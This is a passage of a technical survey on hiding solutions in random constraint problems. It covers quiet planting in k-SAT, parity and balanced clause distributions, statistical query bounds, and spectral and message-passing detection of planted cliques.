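The probability of a planted formula is now proportional to Z_λ, a weighted count of its solutions, instead of the plain number of solutions Z. Each solution's weight is the product of λ_t over all clauses, where t is the number of literals the solution makes true in the clause. The likelihood ratio is Z_λ/E_Q[Z_λ]. In random k-SAT, Z is almost always exponentially below its average, but Z_λ has the same exponent as its average up to a condensation threshold that depends on the weights.

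Krzakala and colleagues use the cavity method to conclude that planted formulas below this threshold share the typical properties of random ones, but they describe their results as conjectures. Earlier second moment calculations prove that the exponents agree over a somewhat smaller range. Equal exponents alone do not imply contiguity, as the graph coloring example showed.

The planted solution is typical of the weighted solutions, but not of all solutions. A uniformly chosen solution of a random formula usually makes more than half of the literals true, because most variables tend to take the value that satisfies the sign they appear with more often.

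| k | Balancing weight q | Exponents proved equal up to | Quiet up to | Random formulas unsatisfiable above | Belief propagation finds the planted solution above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.618 | 2.57 | 2.99 | 4.27 | 2.99 |
| 4 | 0.839 | 7.31 | 8.40 | 9.93 | 10.91 |
| 5 | 0.928 | 17.62 | 19.30 | 21.12 | 35.40 |
| 6 | 0.966 | 39.03 | 41.3 | 43.4 | 111.1 |

The last column comes from the same bias calculation as for coloring. Belief propagation, run with the right weights, now has a uniform fixed point. A small bias shrinks by a factor of b₂² when it passes from one variable to another in the same clause. In 3-SAT a variable belongs to 3α other clauses on average, each with two other variables, so the bias grows when

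6α·b₂² > 1.

With q = 0.618, b₂ is −0.236 and the threshold is 2.99. When an assignment is hidden together with its complement, b₂ is −1/3 and the threshold is 1.5, far below the densities at which Achlioptas and colleagues recommended these formulas as benchmarks.

Krzakala and colleagues therefore consider 3-SAT planted at q = 0.618 easy at every density, although WalkSAT seemed to need exponential time at density 5.5. Above density 2.99, belief propagation or simulated annealing with the right weights moves towards the planted solution. Below that density, the formulas are so sparse that standard methods solve them. Jia and colleagues had tested solvers that did not use the weights.

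With four or more literals per clause, there is a range of clause densities where the planted solution should be hard to find. For five literals, the range runs from 21.12, above which random formulas have no solutions, to 35.40, where belief propagation starts to work. As with coloring above the colorability threshold, the only solutions in this range are close to the planted one. The argument for hardness covers local search and message passing but not every algorithm.

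Quiet planting also produces a kind of solution that no solver had found in large random formulas. Theory predicts that some solutions of these formulas lie in clusters with frozen variables, but all the solutions found before lay outside such clusters. Krzakala and colleagues planted solutions in formulas with six literals per clause and 100,000 variables, at densities above 38, where the planting is still quiet, and found the frozen variables.

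### Balancing pairs leads to parity

For 3-SAT, all the balanced choices form a single family. The condition b₁ = 0 gives

p₁ = 3/4 − p₂/2 and p₃ = 1/4 − p₂/2,

where p₂ can be anything from 0 to 1/2. The upper end, p₂ = 1/2, is an assignment hidden with its complement, and q = 0.618 lies in between at p₂ = 0.354. The pair bias b₂ is −2p₂/3, so belief propagation starts to work at a density of 3/(8p₂²). A smaller p₂ makes this threshold higher, raising it to 9.4 at p₂ = 0.2 and 37.5 at p₂ = 0.1. It exceeds the satisfiability threshold of 4.27 once p₂ is below about 0.30. This is the region in which Krzakala and colleagues expect planted 3-SAT to be extremely hard. They say that an earlier study using WalkSAT had reached qualitatively the same conclusion, but with an approximate boundary.

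However, the clause distributions that best resist belief propagation are also the ones that a slow, exhaustive search can detect at the lowest densities. The search looks for an assignment under which the clauses have the shares p₁, p₂ and p₃. In a random formula, the average number of such assignments is about exp(n·(ln 2 − α·D)), where D is the relative entropy between the planted sign patterns and uniform ones. Above a density of ln 2/D, a random formula typically has no such assignment, so finding one reveals the planting. This threshold falls from 2.67 at p₂ = 0.2 to 1.74 at p₂ = 0.1 and 1 at p₂ = 0.

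Balancing the pairs completely requires b₂ = 0 as well as b₁ = 0. Since b₁ − b₂ = 2p₂/3, this forces p₂ = 0 and gives the shares (3/4, 0, 1/4). Every clause then has an odd number of true literals. No pair of literals reveals anything, but each clause has become a linear equation. If "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" has an odd number of true literals, then

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 0 (modulo 2),

with 1 for true and 0 for false. Gaussian elimination solves such a system in about n³ steps. It also detects the planting, because a random formula with m clauses gives a system that has a solution with probability at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ. For 1,000 variables and 1,020 clauses, this is less than one in a million.

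### How many clauses an efficient test needs

The distribution complexity r is the smallest number of literals in a clause whose truth values are not jointly uniform. It equals the smallest j for which b_j is nonzero, which is 1 for ordinary and deceptive formulas, 2 for the other balanced formulas, and 3 for parity formulas.

A simple test shows why r matters. Suppose that two clauses contain the same r variables in positions whose average product is b. In a planted formula, the products of the signs in these positions agree with probability (1 + b²)/2, compared with 1/2 in a random one. For r = 1 and b = 1/7, this probability is 25/49, the figure behind Berthet's test. Among m clauses there are about m²/2 pairs, and each pair shares r given variables with a probability of order 1/nʳ. The test therefore becomes useful at about

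m ≈ n^(r/2) clauses.

For parity with 10,000 variables, this is a million clauses, or 100 per variable. Even then, only about three pairs of clauses contain the same three variables, so a reliable test needs a few times more. At the satisfiability threshold, the expected number of such pairs is about 0.005. Feldman and colleagues have an efficient algorithm that finds the planted assignment itself with about n^(r/2) clauses, up to logarithmic factors. The assignment is already the only solution at order n log n clauses, so for r of three or more there is a wide gap between what determines the solution and what known efficient methods need to find it. (Gaussian elimination for pure parity is the exception.)

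To explain the gap, they study statistical query algorithms, which have no direct access to the clauses. Such an algorithm chooses a function that assigns each possible clause a value between 0 and 1, then receives an estimate of the function's average over the clause distribution. If the true average is p, the estimate may be off by up to √(p(1 − p)/N), or 1/N if that is larger. This is roughly the accuracy of averaging over N random clauses, although the theorem allows worst-case errors within this bound. Many standard methods fit this description, including simulated annealing, spectral methods and most convex optimization.

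Their theorem states that an algorithm making polynomially many queries needs N to be about nʳ, up to logarithmic factors, just to tell planted clauses from random ones. A calculation for parity shows where this figure comes from. Suppose the algorithm guesses an assignment and asks how often it makes an odd number of literals true. For random clauses, the answer is 1/2. For planted ones, it is

1/2 + (2a − 1)³/2,

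where a is the fraction of variables on which the guess agrees with the hidden assignment. For a random guess, 2a − 1 is of order 1/√n, so the answer shifts by only about n^(−3/2). Seeing a shift this small takes an N of about n³. Trying many guesses barely helps, since the best of w guesses raises 2a − 1 only to about √(ln w/n). The main difficulty of the proof is to show that no cleverer query does much better.

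The bound of nʳ is the square of the n^(r/2) clauses that efficient algorithms need when they can see the clauses. The test above does better because it compares two clauses, which averages over single clauses do not allow. Feldman and colleagues therefore consider a stronger kind of query, which draws a fresh random clause and returns one of L possible values. The number of queries times L must then be at least about (n/log n)ʳ. With L = n^(r/2), an algorithm needs at least about n^(r/2) queries, and theirs comes close to this with L of about that size.

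The barrier at n^(r/2) depends on this choice of L. If L were large enough for a query to return the whole clause, the bound would be trivial. The theorem holds unconditionally for a broad class of algorithms, but that class excludes some efficient ones, such as Gaussian elimination. Low-degree tests, another restricted class, provide separate evidence.

A statistical query algorithm that refutes random k-SAT would also detect parity planting, so the same bound supports Feige's hypothesis for this class of algorithms. The bound also limits convex relaxations, which replace the search for an assignment with an easier problem over continuous variables. A relaxation that adds up a separate penalty for each clause needs at least about n^(r/2) dimensions to distinguish planted from random clauses, whatever method one uses to solve it.

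Feldman and colleagues first conjectured that the barrier would hold for every efficient algorithm as long as the sign distribution was far enough from linear. Applebaum and Lovett disproved this with an algorithm that fixes some variables and applies Gaussian elimination to the rest. The revised conjecture adds noise and says that every polynomial-time test needs about n^(r/2) clauses if a fixed fraction of the clauses is completely random.

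### Longer clauses without pure parity

The hidden assignment violates a fraction 1/2ᵏ of completely random clauses with k literals each, so including them spoils a benchmark that is meant to be satisfiable. With four or more literals per clause, there is another way to stop Gaussian elimination from solving the instance, and it keeps every clause satisfied.

If r = k, only the product of all k literals can be biased, so a sign pattern has probability

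(1 + b_k·y)/2ᵏ,

where y is +1 or −1, depending on whether the number of false literals is even or odd. The pattern with all literals false must have probability zero, which forces b_k to be +1 or −1. Half of all patterns then never occur, and the others are equally likely. The highest complexity is therefore possible only with pure parity.

Feldman and colleagues note that satisfiable formulas with r = k − 1 are also easy to generate. One way is to allow a bias in the products of k − 1 literals as well. For a small number β between 0 and 1/k, give each pattern with t true literals the probability

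2βt/2ᵏ if t is even, and (2 − 2βt)/2ᵏ if t is odd.

The pattern with no true literals then has probability zero, and every set of k − 2 literals is uniform. With k = 3, this gives the balanced family from before, with p₂ = 3β/2. With k = 4 and β = 1/8, the result is:

| True literals in a clause of four | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random signs | 1/16 | 4/16 | 6/16 | 4/16 | 1/16 |
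| Pure parity | 0 | 8/16 | 0 | 8/16 | 0 |
| β = 1/8 | 0 | 7/16 | 3/16 | 5/16 | 1/16 |

In the last row, every clause is satisfied, and the truth values of any two literals in a clause are uniformly distributed. A quarter of the clauses have an even number of true literals, so a quarter of the equations used in Gaussian elimination would be wrong. If one picks n equations at random, the chance that all are correct is about 0.75ⁿ. Feldman and colleagues say that algebraic attacks fail for almost all distributions on sign patterns.

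Moving from three to four literals matters because r = k − 1 rises from 2 to 3. With r = 2, pairs of literals are biased, and belief propagation finds the planted solution at a constant density. Pairs carry no information when r = 3, so the uniform fixed point stays stable at every constant density, and the general-purpose tests need about n^1.5 clauses. These formulas are still not statistically quiet, since by the same entropy calculation as for 3-SAT, an exhaustive search detects them above about 3.75 clauses per variable. With four literals, the weighted planting of Krzakala and colleagues stays quiet up to 8.40 clauses per variable, but belief propagation reveals the planted solution above 10.91.

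### Planting several solutions

All these methods except adding the complement hide a single assignment. They choose the sign pattern independently of the variables in the clause, and Ahmadi and colleagues show that this rules out most second solutions. If a second assignment differs from the hidden one on at least k variables and agrees with it on at least k others, then for any sign pattern it uses, the generator can produce a clause whose true literals fall on variables where the assignments differ and whose false literals fall on variables where they agree. The second assignment makes every literal in this clause false. The argument does not apply to the complement, because it agrees with the hidden assignment on no variables.

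Ahmadi and colleagues therefore let the signs depend on the variables. For 3-SAT, their method can hide any three assignments while keeping single literals balanced. Suppose that a clause contains x₁, x₂ and x₃, and that the hidden assignments give these variables the following values:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | true | false |
| B | false | false | true |
| C | true | false | true |

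A and B each give x₁ and x₂ equal values, so if exactly one of these two variables is negated, exactly one of the first two literals is true under each of A and B. C gives x₂ and x₃ different values, so if both or neither of them are negated, exactly one of the last two literals is true under C. Two clauses meet both conditions, "x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃" and "not x₁ or x₂ or x₃". All three assignments satisfy both clauses, and if the generator picks one of the two clauses at random, each variable is equally likely to be negated or not.

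The general construction uses a binary linear code, which is a set of strings of k bits closed under addition modulo 2. Let d be its dimension, meaning that sums of d basic strings produce all the others, and suppose that every nonzero string contains at least r ones. For each clause, the generator goes through the d basic strings in turn:

1. The ones in the string select some positions in the clause.
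2. The remaining assignments fall into two groups, according to whether they make an even or odd number of the selected variables true.
3. For the larger group, the generator requires an odd number of true literals in these positions. At least one literal is then true, so every assignment in the group satisfies the clause and needs no further attention.

Each step deals with at least half of the remaining assignments, so d steps are enough for up to 2ᵈ − 1 assignments. The generator then picks a sign pattern at random from those that meet all d requirements. Every nonzero string in the code has at least r ones, so any condition obtained by combining the requirements involves at least r positions. Any r − 1 literals therefore remain uniform, and the distribution complexity is at least r.

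The choice of code determines the trade-off between hiding the assignment well and having more solutions. With seven literals per clause, four standard codes give the following options.

| Dimension d | Solutions planted | r | Clauses at the statistical query barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | n^3.5 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | n² |
| 4 | 15 | 3 | n^1.5 |
| 6 | 63 | 2 | n |

The designer can freely choose the distances between the hidden assignments, but not the assignments themselves, because a test could check a known list. The generator therefore picks a random set of variables and reverses their values in all the assignments, so any two assignments still differ on the same variables. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that the bound for statistical queries still holds when signs depend on the variables, and they leave low-degree tests to future work. The formula may also have solutions other than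 the planted ones.

They acknowledge that methods based on Gaussian elimination can solve these formulas. With one planted solution, the construction is pure parity and Gaussian elimination applies directly. With more, a given assignment has to meet only one of the d requirements in each clause, and which one can vary. A test can combine the d requirements into a single polynomial equation of degree d that all the hidden assignments satisfy. Treating every product of up to d variables as a new unknown makes the equations linear, but the test then needs at least as many clauses as there are unknowns, about nᵈ/d!. For the code with seven solutions, this is of order n³, more than the n² at the statistical query barrier. This attack is therefore a threat mainly when d is small compared with r/2.

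Ahmadi and colleagues suggest adding a small amount of noise as a remedy, but they do not analyze how much is needed. Too little noise would not help hide a single planted solution. With 200 variables and 1% of the equations wrong, 200 equations chosen at random are all correct 13% of the time, so a few attempts are enough to find a correct set. With 10% wrong, the chance is less than one in a billion.

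If the noise consists of completely random clauses, the formula may also lose its planted solutions. In a formula with a million seven-literal clauses, 1% noise means 10,000 random clauses, and each hidden assignment violates about 78 of them. Redrawing the violated clauses would keep the formula satisfiable but bring back a small literal bias, which would return the distribution complexity to 1. For a single hidden assignment, b₁ would be 0.01/127, or about 0.00008. With 10,000 variables, detecting a bias this small by counting literals would take more than ten billion clauses.

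## Detecting a planted clique from edges, degrees and eigenvalues

In coloring and satisfiability, whether planting can be detected depends on the density of constraints. In the planted clique problem, the edge probability stays at 1/2, and detection depends on the clique size s. The examples in this section all use a graph with n = 10,000 vertices. In a graph this large, no test does much better than guessing when the planted clique has 20 vertices. Exhaustive search detects a planted clique of 22 vertices, and simple fast tests begin to work at around 100.

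### Cliques that a random graph already contains

A set of s vertices has s(s − 1)/2 pairs, so in a random graph it forms a clique with probability 2^(−s(s−1)/2). Multiplying this by the number of such sets gives the average number of cliques, E_Q[Z].

| Clique size | Average number in a random graph | Total variation distance between planted and random |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 0.006 |
| 20 | 26,000 | 0.01 |
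| 21 | 12 | about 0.13 |
| 22 | 0.0025 | above 0.997 |
| 25 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | almost exactly 1 |

At size 15, the standard deviation of Z is 1.5% of its average, so the likelihood ratio Z/E_Q[Z] is almost always close to one. Most of this variation comes from the number of edges, since a graph with more edges than usual also has more cliques. At size 22, a random graph hardly ever contains a clique of the planted size, so finding one reveals the planting. For large n, the change between these two cases occurs near 2 log₂ n. At n = 10,000 that is 26.6, but lower-order terms bring the actual figure down to about 21.

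A distance of 0.01 allows an algorithm to find a 20-vertex clique in one planted graph out of 200 and never find one in a random graph. Even such rare success could be a problem in cryptography. *Hiding Cliques for Cryptographic Security* (Juels and Peinado, 2000) rules it out for large n when the planted clique has at most (2 − ε)·log₂ n vertices, for any fixed ε > 0. If a polynomial-time algorithm finds a clique of that size in planted graphs with probability at least one over some polynomial in n, it also does so in ordinary random graphs, though the polynomial may be larger.

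The proof uses the likelihood ratio as the planting trick does, but in the other direction. Juels and Peinado show that E_Q[Z²]/E_Q[Z]² is below n⁶, a bound they describe as far from tight. Graphs with a likelihood ratio above n^(2h) therefore have a total planted probability of at most about n^(6−h). If an algorithm succeeds on planted graphs with probability n^(−j), and h is large enough compared with j, most of its successes must be on graphs with a ratio below n^(2h). Those graphs are at most n^(2h) times rarer in the random model, so the algorithm's success probability on random graphs is also only polynomially small.

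The theorem is useful because large cliques in random graphs seem hard to find. A greedy algorithm repeatedly adds a vertex that has edges to all the vertices chosen so far. Each addition halves the number of candidates, so the algorithm runs out of them after about log₂ n steps, or 13 for n = 10,000. In the 1970s, Karp asked for a polynomial-time algorithm that finds cliques of (1 + ε)·log₂ n vertices, and nobody has found one. If none exists, planting a clique of (3/2)·log₂ n vertices, here about 20, does not make a clique of that size easier to find.

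The theorem does not extend to planted cliques larger than 2 log₂ n, where exhaustive search can detect the planting. For n = 10,000, a search that builds up every clique one vertex at a time would go through about 2 × 10²⁰ cliques. In general, the number is n raised to a power of order log n, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than the size of the exponential searches needed for coloring.

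### Counting edges

The simplest fast test counts edges. A random graph on 10,000 vertices has 24,997,500 edges on average, with a standard deviation of 3,535. Planting a clique on s vertices adds s(s − 1)/4 edges on average, because about half the pairs inside it already have an edge. That is 2,475 edges (0.70 standard deviations) for a clique of 100 vertices and 9,950 edges (2.8 standard deviations) for one of 200. With a cutoff halfway between the average edge counts with and without a planted clique, the test is right about 64% of the time for 100 vertices and 92% for 200.

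In general, the separation is about

0.71·s²/n standard deviations.

The test is therefore almost always right only when s grows faster than √n. For smaller cliques, its advantage over guessing is of order s²/n. The test gives no information about which vertices form the clique.

### Looking at degrees

Planting concentrates the extra edges on s vertices. A vertex of the random graph has about 5,000 neighbors, with a standard deviation of 50, and a vertex of the clique gains about s/2. If the clique has 200 vertices, their degrees are on average two standard deviations above those of ordinary vertices. But about 2.3% of the ordinary vertices also have degrees that high, so about 230 of them are mixed in with the upper half of the clique.

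Kučera's method from 1995 simply takes the s vertices with the highest degrees. For this to return exactly the clique, s/2 has to exceed the sum of two deviations. The highest degree among the ordinary vertices lies about √(n ln n/2) above their average, and the lowest degree in the clique lies about √(n ln s/2) below the clique's average. When s is close to √n, ln s is about half of ln n, which gives the condition

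s > (1 + √2)·√(n ln n).

With 10,000 vertices, it takes a clique of about 700 to separate the two groups. (Tramel, Kumar and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Estimation*, give a threshold of √(2n ln n), which would be 429 vertices. This is too low, because it allows only for the first of the two deviations, although their proof bounds both.)

We can find smaller cliques by using degrees only to identify a few members. In *Finding Planted Cliques in Sublinear Time*, Mardia, Asi and Chandrasekher (2020) complete the clique from about 2 log₂ n known members, which is 27 here. A vertex outside the clique has edges to all 27 with probability 2⁻²⁷, so any vertex with edges to all of them almost certainly belongs to the clique. With a clique of 300 vertices, the 27 vertices of highest degree are all members in more than 90% of graphs. For large n, however, this method still needs a clique of order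 √(n log n).

Larger cliques can be found without reading the whole graph. If the clique has 700 vertices, a random sample of 400 vertices contains about 28 members, which can be identified by their degrees. Computing these degrees and then completing the clique requires reading about 4 million of the 50 million pairs.

### The largest eigenvalue

Using the whole graph at once removes the logarithm. Let W be the matrix whose entry W_ij is 1 if an edge joins vertices i and j and −1 if not, with zeros on the diagonal. In a random graph, the entries above the diagonal are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The eigenvalues of W then fill the range from −2√n to 2√n, here from −200 to 200, and the largest one varies by less than 1 from graph to graph.

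Planting adds approximately the matrix uuᵀ, where u is the vector with a 1 for every clique vertex and a 0 for every other vertex. By itself, uuᵀ has only one nonzero eigenvalue, which is s. To see what happens when random noise R is added, suppose that v is an eigenvector of R + uuᵀ with eigenvalue μ. Then (μ − R)v = u·(uᵀv), and multiplying both sides by uᵀ(μ − R)⁻¹ gives

uᵀ(μ − R)⁻¹u = 1.

The diagonal entries of (μ − R)⁻¹ are all close to a common value g, and the others are small and largely cancel out. Since u contains s ones, the equation becomes s·g = 1. A standard calculation that removes one row and column from R gives a second equation, g = 1/(μ − n·g). Substituting g = 1/s yields

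μ = s + n/s.

Outside the range of the random eigenvalues, g is always below 1/√n, so there is a solution only when s exceeds √n. Smaller cliques produce no eigenvalue outside that range. A clique of 200 vertices produces an eigenvalue of about 250, well above the top of the random range at 200.

| Clique size | Edge count, in standard deviations | Gain in degree, in standard deviations | Largest eigenvalue |
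|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.70 | 1.0 | 200 |
| 150 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 217 |
| 200 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 250 |
| 300 | 6.3 | 3.0 | 333 |
| 700 | 35 | 7.0 | 714 |

At 150 vertices, the edge count with its best cutoff is wrong about one time in five, while the eigenvalue already stands out clearly. Both tests need cliques of order √n, but the eigenvalue test is almost always right once the clique is larger than √n by any fixed factor.

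The largest eigenvalue of W can also show that a graph has no large clique. In any graph with a clique of s vertices, this eigenvalue is at least s − 1, so a value of 200 proves that no clique has more than 201 vertices. This is a refutation in the strict sense, but the bound is far above the true maximum of about 21. Anyone who knows a planted clique of n^0.49 vertices can prove that it exists by pointing it out. In a question reported in *Finding a Large Hidden Clique in a Random Graph* (Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov, 1998), Saks asked whether someone with unlimited computing power could likewise give a short proof that a random graph has no such clique. Alon and colleagues knew of no way to do this for cliques much smaller than √n.

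### From the eigenvector to the clique

The eigenvector for the outlying eigenvalue also helps locate the clique. According to Tramel and colleagues, its correlation with the clique is √(1 − n/s²) when s is above √n and zero when s is below. For a clique of 200 vertices, the correlation is 0.87, which is high but not enough to identify the members without error.

Alon and colleagues correct the errors with a second step. They use the ordinary adjacency matrix, which has zeros where W has −1. Its largest eigenvalue is about n/2 and reflects the average degree, so the clique shows up in the second eigenvector instead. Their algorithm works as follows:

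1. Select the s vertices with the largest entries in the second eigenvector, ignoring signs.
2. Output every vertex that has edges to at least three quarters of the selected set.

If s is at least 10√n, at least five sixths of the selected vertices provably belong to the clique. A clique member therefore has edges to at least about 5/6 of the selected set. An outsider has edges to about half the clique and possibly to all of the selected outsiders, so it has edges to at most about 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 of the selected set. The cutoff of 3/4 separates the two groups.

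For n = 10,000, the proof works only for cliques of at least 1,000 vertices, which can be found from degrees alone. With these constants, the guarantee improves on the degree method only for graphs with tens of millions of vertices. However, the factor of 10 comes from the proof, and the eigenvector contains information about much smaller cliques.

### Searching within common neighborhoods

Alon and colleagues find cliques smaller than √n by looking inside the common neighborhood of a few vertices. Suppose a clique of 50 vertices is hidden among the 10,000, too few to produce an outlying eigenvalue. Someone who knew four of its members could keep only the vertices that have edges to all four. About 1/16 of the outsiders, or 622, would remain, along with the other 46 members of the clique. The clique would now be 1.8 times the square root of the number of vertices, large enough for the eigenvalue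 method to detect. The selection does not depend on the edges among the remaining vertices, so this smaller graph is again a random graph with a planted clique.

Since nobody knows four members of the clique in advance, the algorithm tries sets of four vertices until the result is a clique of the right size. There are about 4 × 10¹⁴ such sets. Kunisky and Mao (2026) point out in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* that choosing sets at random takes far fewer attempts than going through all of them. Four random vertices all belong to the clique with probability 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the algorithm needs about two billion attempts on average. In general, choosing sets of t vertices at random reduces the number of attempts from about nᵗ to about n^(t/2).

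Each extra known member halves the number of outsiders and so reduces the smallest detectable clique by a factor of √2. For any constant c > 0, this method can detect cliques of c√n vertices in polynomial time, with the exponent of the running time growing like log(1/c). For cliques of n^0.4 vertices, the number of known members, t, would have to grow in proportion to log n, and the running time would no longer be polynomial.

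The same idea strengthens refutation. For any vertex in a clique, the rest of the clique lies in that vertex's neighborhood, which has about 5,000 vertices. Checking the largest eigenvalue of each of the 10,000 neighborhoods therefore lowers the proven upper bound on clique size from 201 vertices to about 143.

### Message passing below the eigenvalue threshold

Among fast algorithms that do not first search for a few of the clique's members, Deshpande and Montanari's method long had the best constant multiplying √n. It finds cliques of more than √(n/e) ≈ 0.61√n vertices, or about 61 when n = 10,000. Its running time is of order n² log n, close to the time needed to read the graph.

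One usually computes a largest eigenvector by starting with a score for each vertex and multiplying the scores by the matrix again and again. Deshpande and Montanari apply a function f to every score before each multiplication. They also send separate messages along the edges, as in belief propagation, so that a vertex's own earlier score does not come straight back to it. Tramel and colleagues explain the effect in notes on lectures by Montanari. If one scales the scores so that outsiders have mean 0 and variance 1, the clique members have some mean μ and also variance 1. One round changes μ to

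κ·E[f(μ + X)] / √E[f(X)²],

where κ = s/√n and X is a standard normal variable.

Leaving the scores unchanged, with f(x) = x, gives a new mean of κμ. It grows only if κ is above 1, which is the eigenvalue threshold. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best choice is f(x) = exp(μx), which rewards high scores much more strongly. The mean then changes to

κ·exp(μ²/2).

If κ is at most 1/√e ≈ 0.607, this rule has a fixed point, and the mean settles at it. For larger κ there is no fixed point, so the mean grows without limit. With κ = 0.55, the mean settles at about 0.7, and the members remain hidden among the many outsiders. With κ = 0.65, the mean starts at 0.65, passes 1 in the fifth round and reaches 15 in the eleventh.

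Deshpande and Montanari asked whether √(n/e) was a limit for all algorithms this fast or only for theirs. In September 2026, Kunisky and Mao published an algorithm that works for smaller cliques.

### Counting signed patterns

The algorithm generalizes edge counting. A pattern is a small connected graph with v vertices, such as a path or a triangle. The algorithm places the pattern on the large graph in every possible way, multiplies the entries W_ij along the edges of each placement, and adds up the products. In a random graph, every product is zero on average. In a planted graph, the product is always 1 for a placement inside the clique and still zero on average for any other.

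Kunisky and Mao add up these signed counts for a whole family of patterns. If the family contains N_v labeled graphs with v vertices, then for large n their formulas separate the planted average from the random one by about

√(N_v/v!)·(s/√n)ᵛ

standard deviations of the random model. A single edge has v = 2 and N_v = 1, which gives the 0.71·s²/n from before.

More patterns give a stronger signal, and there are v^(v−2) labeled trees with v vertices. With s = √n, trees with ten vertices give a separation of 5.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.71 for single edges. As v increases, v^(v−2)/v! grows like eᵛ up to powers of v, so the separation behaves like (√e·s/√n)ᵛ, which increases with v exactly when s > √(n/e). Tree counts therefore have the same threshold as message passing, and Kunisky and Mao report that specialists already considered the two methods essentially equivalent.

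Detecting smaller cliques requires patterns with cycles, which are more numerous than trees but harder to count. Kunisky and Mao choose them by treewidth, which measures how far a graph is from being a tree. Trees have treewidth 1. A graph of treewidth 2 consists of overlapping groups of at most three vertices, linked like a tree. The number of connected graphs with v vertices and treewidth at most 2 grows like 9.07ᵛ·v!, so these patterns can detect cliques of more than √(n/9.07) ≈ 0.332√n vertices.

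Trying every placement would take about nᵛ steps, which is not polynomial because v must grow with n. Kunisky and Mao instead color the vertices of the large graph at random with v colors and count only the placements that use each color once. A program that builds a placement piece by piece then needs to store only the colors it has used, not the vertices. For patterns of treewidth at most t, this takes about n^(t+1) steps. Fast matrix multiplication reduces the exponent for treewidth 2 from 3 to about 2.37.

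They also combine tree counts with the search in common neighborhoods, using a sequence of rectangular matrix multiplications to process all the chosen vertex sets together. The table compares their running times with the best they could derive from earlier methods, for algorithms that may use randomness.

| Clique size | Size at n = 10,000 | Running time, earlier methods | Running time, Kunisky and Mao |
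|---|---|---|---|
| 0.607√n | 61 | n^2.00 | n^2.00 |
| 0.429√n | 43 | n^2.50 | n^2.04 |
| 0.332√n | 33 | n^3.00 | n^2.37 |
| 0.215√n | 21 | n^3.50 | n^2.79 |
| 0.152√n | 15 | n^4.00 | n^3.25 |

For small cliques, halving the size still multiplies the running time by about n. The improvement is a further factor of about n^0.8. If two n × n matrices can be multiplied in about n² time, as many expect, cliques of size 0.332√n, in the third row, would also take only about n² time. Deshpande and Montanari's threshold would then not be a fundamental limit for algorithms of that speed.

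These results describe the limit of very large graphs. At n = 10,000, the last row corresponds to a clique of 15 vertices, which no algorithm can detect because random graphs contain so many of them. The proof also limits the patterns to log₂ n/(5 log₂ log₂ n) vertices, which is less than one at this size and reaches three only when n is around 10³⁰. The method may still work on graphs of practical size, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

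### The planted clique conjecture

All these improvements are to the constant in front of √n. Under the planted clique conjecture, the exponent 1/2 cannot be improved, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm reliably detects planted cliques of at most n^(1/2−ε) vertices. In *Almost-Linear Planted Cliques Elude the Metropolis Process*, Chen, Mossel and Zadik (2022) describe a stronger version, in which no polynomial-time algorithm can find the clique if s grows more slowly than √n.

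Nobody has derived the conjecture from a standard assumption such as P ≠ NP. Finding large cliques is known to be extremely hard in the worst case, even approximately, but that result concerns specially constructed graphs, not random ones. The evidence for the conjecture consists of decades of failed attempts to refute it and proofs that particular kinds of algorithms fail.

One such proof concerns low-degree polynomials. Any polynomial in the entries of W is a weighted sum of signed patterns, and a low-degree polynomial contains only patterns with few edges. When s is below √n, the factor (s/√n)ᵛ shrinks with each added vertex, and only a very large number of patterns can make up for it. Even with all 2^(v(v−1)/2) labeled graphs on v vertices, the signal stays below the noise until v reaches about 4ε·log₂ n. For a clique of 40 vertices in a graph of 10,000, the signal catches up with the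 noise at v = 12, and a pattern with 12 vertices has about 10⁴⁸ placements. The color-based method does not help, because most of these patterns are too dense to have a small treewidth.

Kunisky and Mao show that sums over some large families of patterns would detect cliques much smaller than √n, but no efficient algorithm can compute these sums if the conjecture is true. One example is the number of cliques with (2 + ε)·log₂ n vertices, a polynomial of degree about 2 log₂² n.

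Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, argues that low-degree polynomials tend to match the best known methods for problems of this kind. Beating √n would therefore take a major breakthrough, if it is possible at all. He also warns against trusting such predictions too much, since the proof does not cover algorithms that low-degree polynomials cannot simulate. Gaussian elimination, which solves planted parity formulas, is one such algorithm, but nobody has found a similar one for cliques.

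Two other classes of algorithms run into the same barrier. Statistical query algorithms fail below √n in a bipartite version of the problem, where edges run only between two groups of vertices. The sum-of-squares method replaces the search for a clique with a sequence of increasingly accurate convex problems. Level d takes n^(O(d)) time, and according to Kunisky and Mao, the best results show that it fails for cliques of up to n^(1/2 − c·√(d/log n)) vertices, for some constant c. This supports the conjecture for every exponent below 1/2 but leaves open a narrow range of clique sizes just under √n.

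Researchers often cite a 1992 result of Jerrum as the first evidence for the conjecture. Jerrum studied the Metropolis process, which moves from clique to clique by adding or removing one vertex at a time and favors larger cliques. He proved that it can take more than polynomial time to reach a clique of even (1 + ε)·log₂ n vertices when the planted clique has n^α vertices for some α below 1/2. The result is weaker than it looks because his proof applied only to certain bad starting points.

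Chen and colleagues prove that the Metropolis process fails for every α below 1, and over a wide range of temperatures even when it starts from the empty set. With α = 0.9, the clique would contain almost 4,000 of 10,000 vertices, and the vertex degrees would be enough to find it. The process's failure below √n therefore reflects its own weakness and is little evidence that the problem is hard there. The results on low-degree polynomials are more informative, because those polynomials do succeed once the clique size is a suitable constant times √n.

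If the conjecture is true, no efficient test can do much better below √n than edge counting, which has a small advantage of order s²/n. Researchers have used the conjecture to argue that many other statistical problems are hard, such as finding a few relevant variables in high-dimensional data. A fast algorithm for planted cliques of n^0.49 vertices would undermine those arguments too.

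## Planting that only efficient tests fail to see

Slow tests detect planted cliques far smaller than √n and planted 5-colorings in graphs with an average degree between 13.67 and 16, but nobody knows a fast test for either. Much of the evidence that none exists comes from proofs that low-degree polynomials fail to detect the planting. Some researchers have also redesigned the planting so that these polynomials fail.

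### The low-degree advantage

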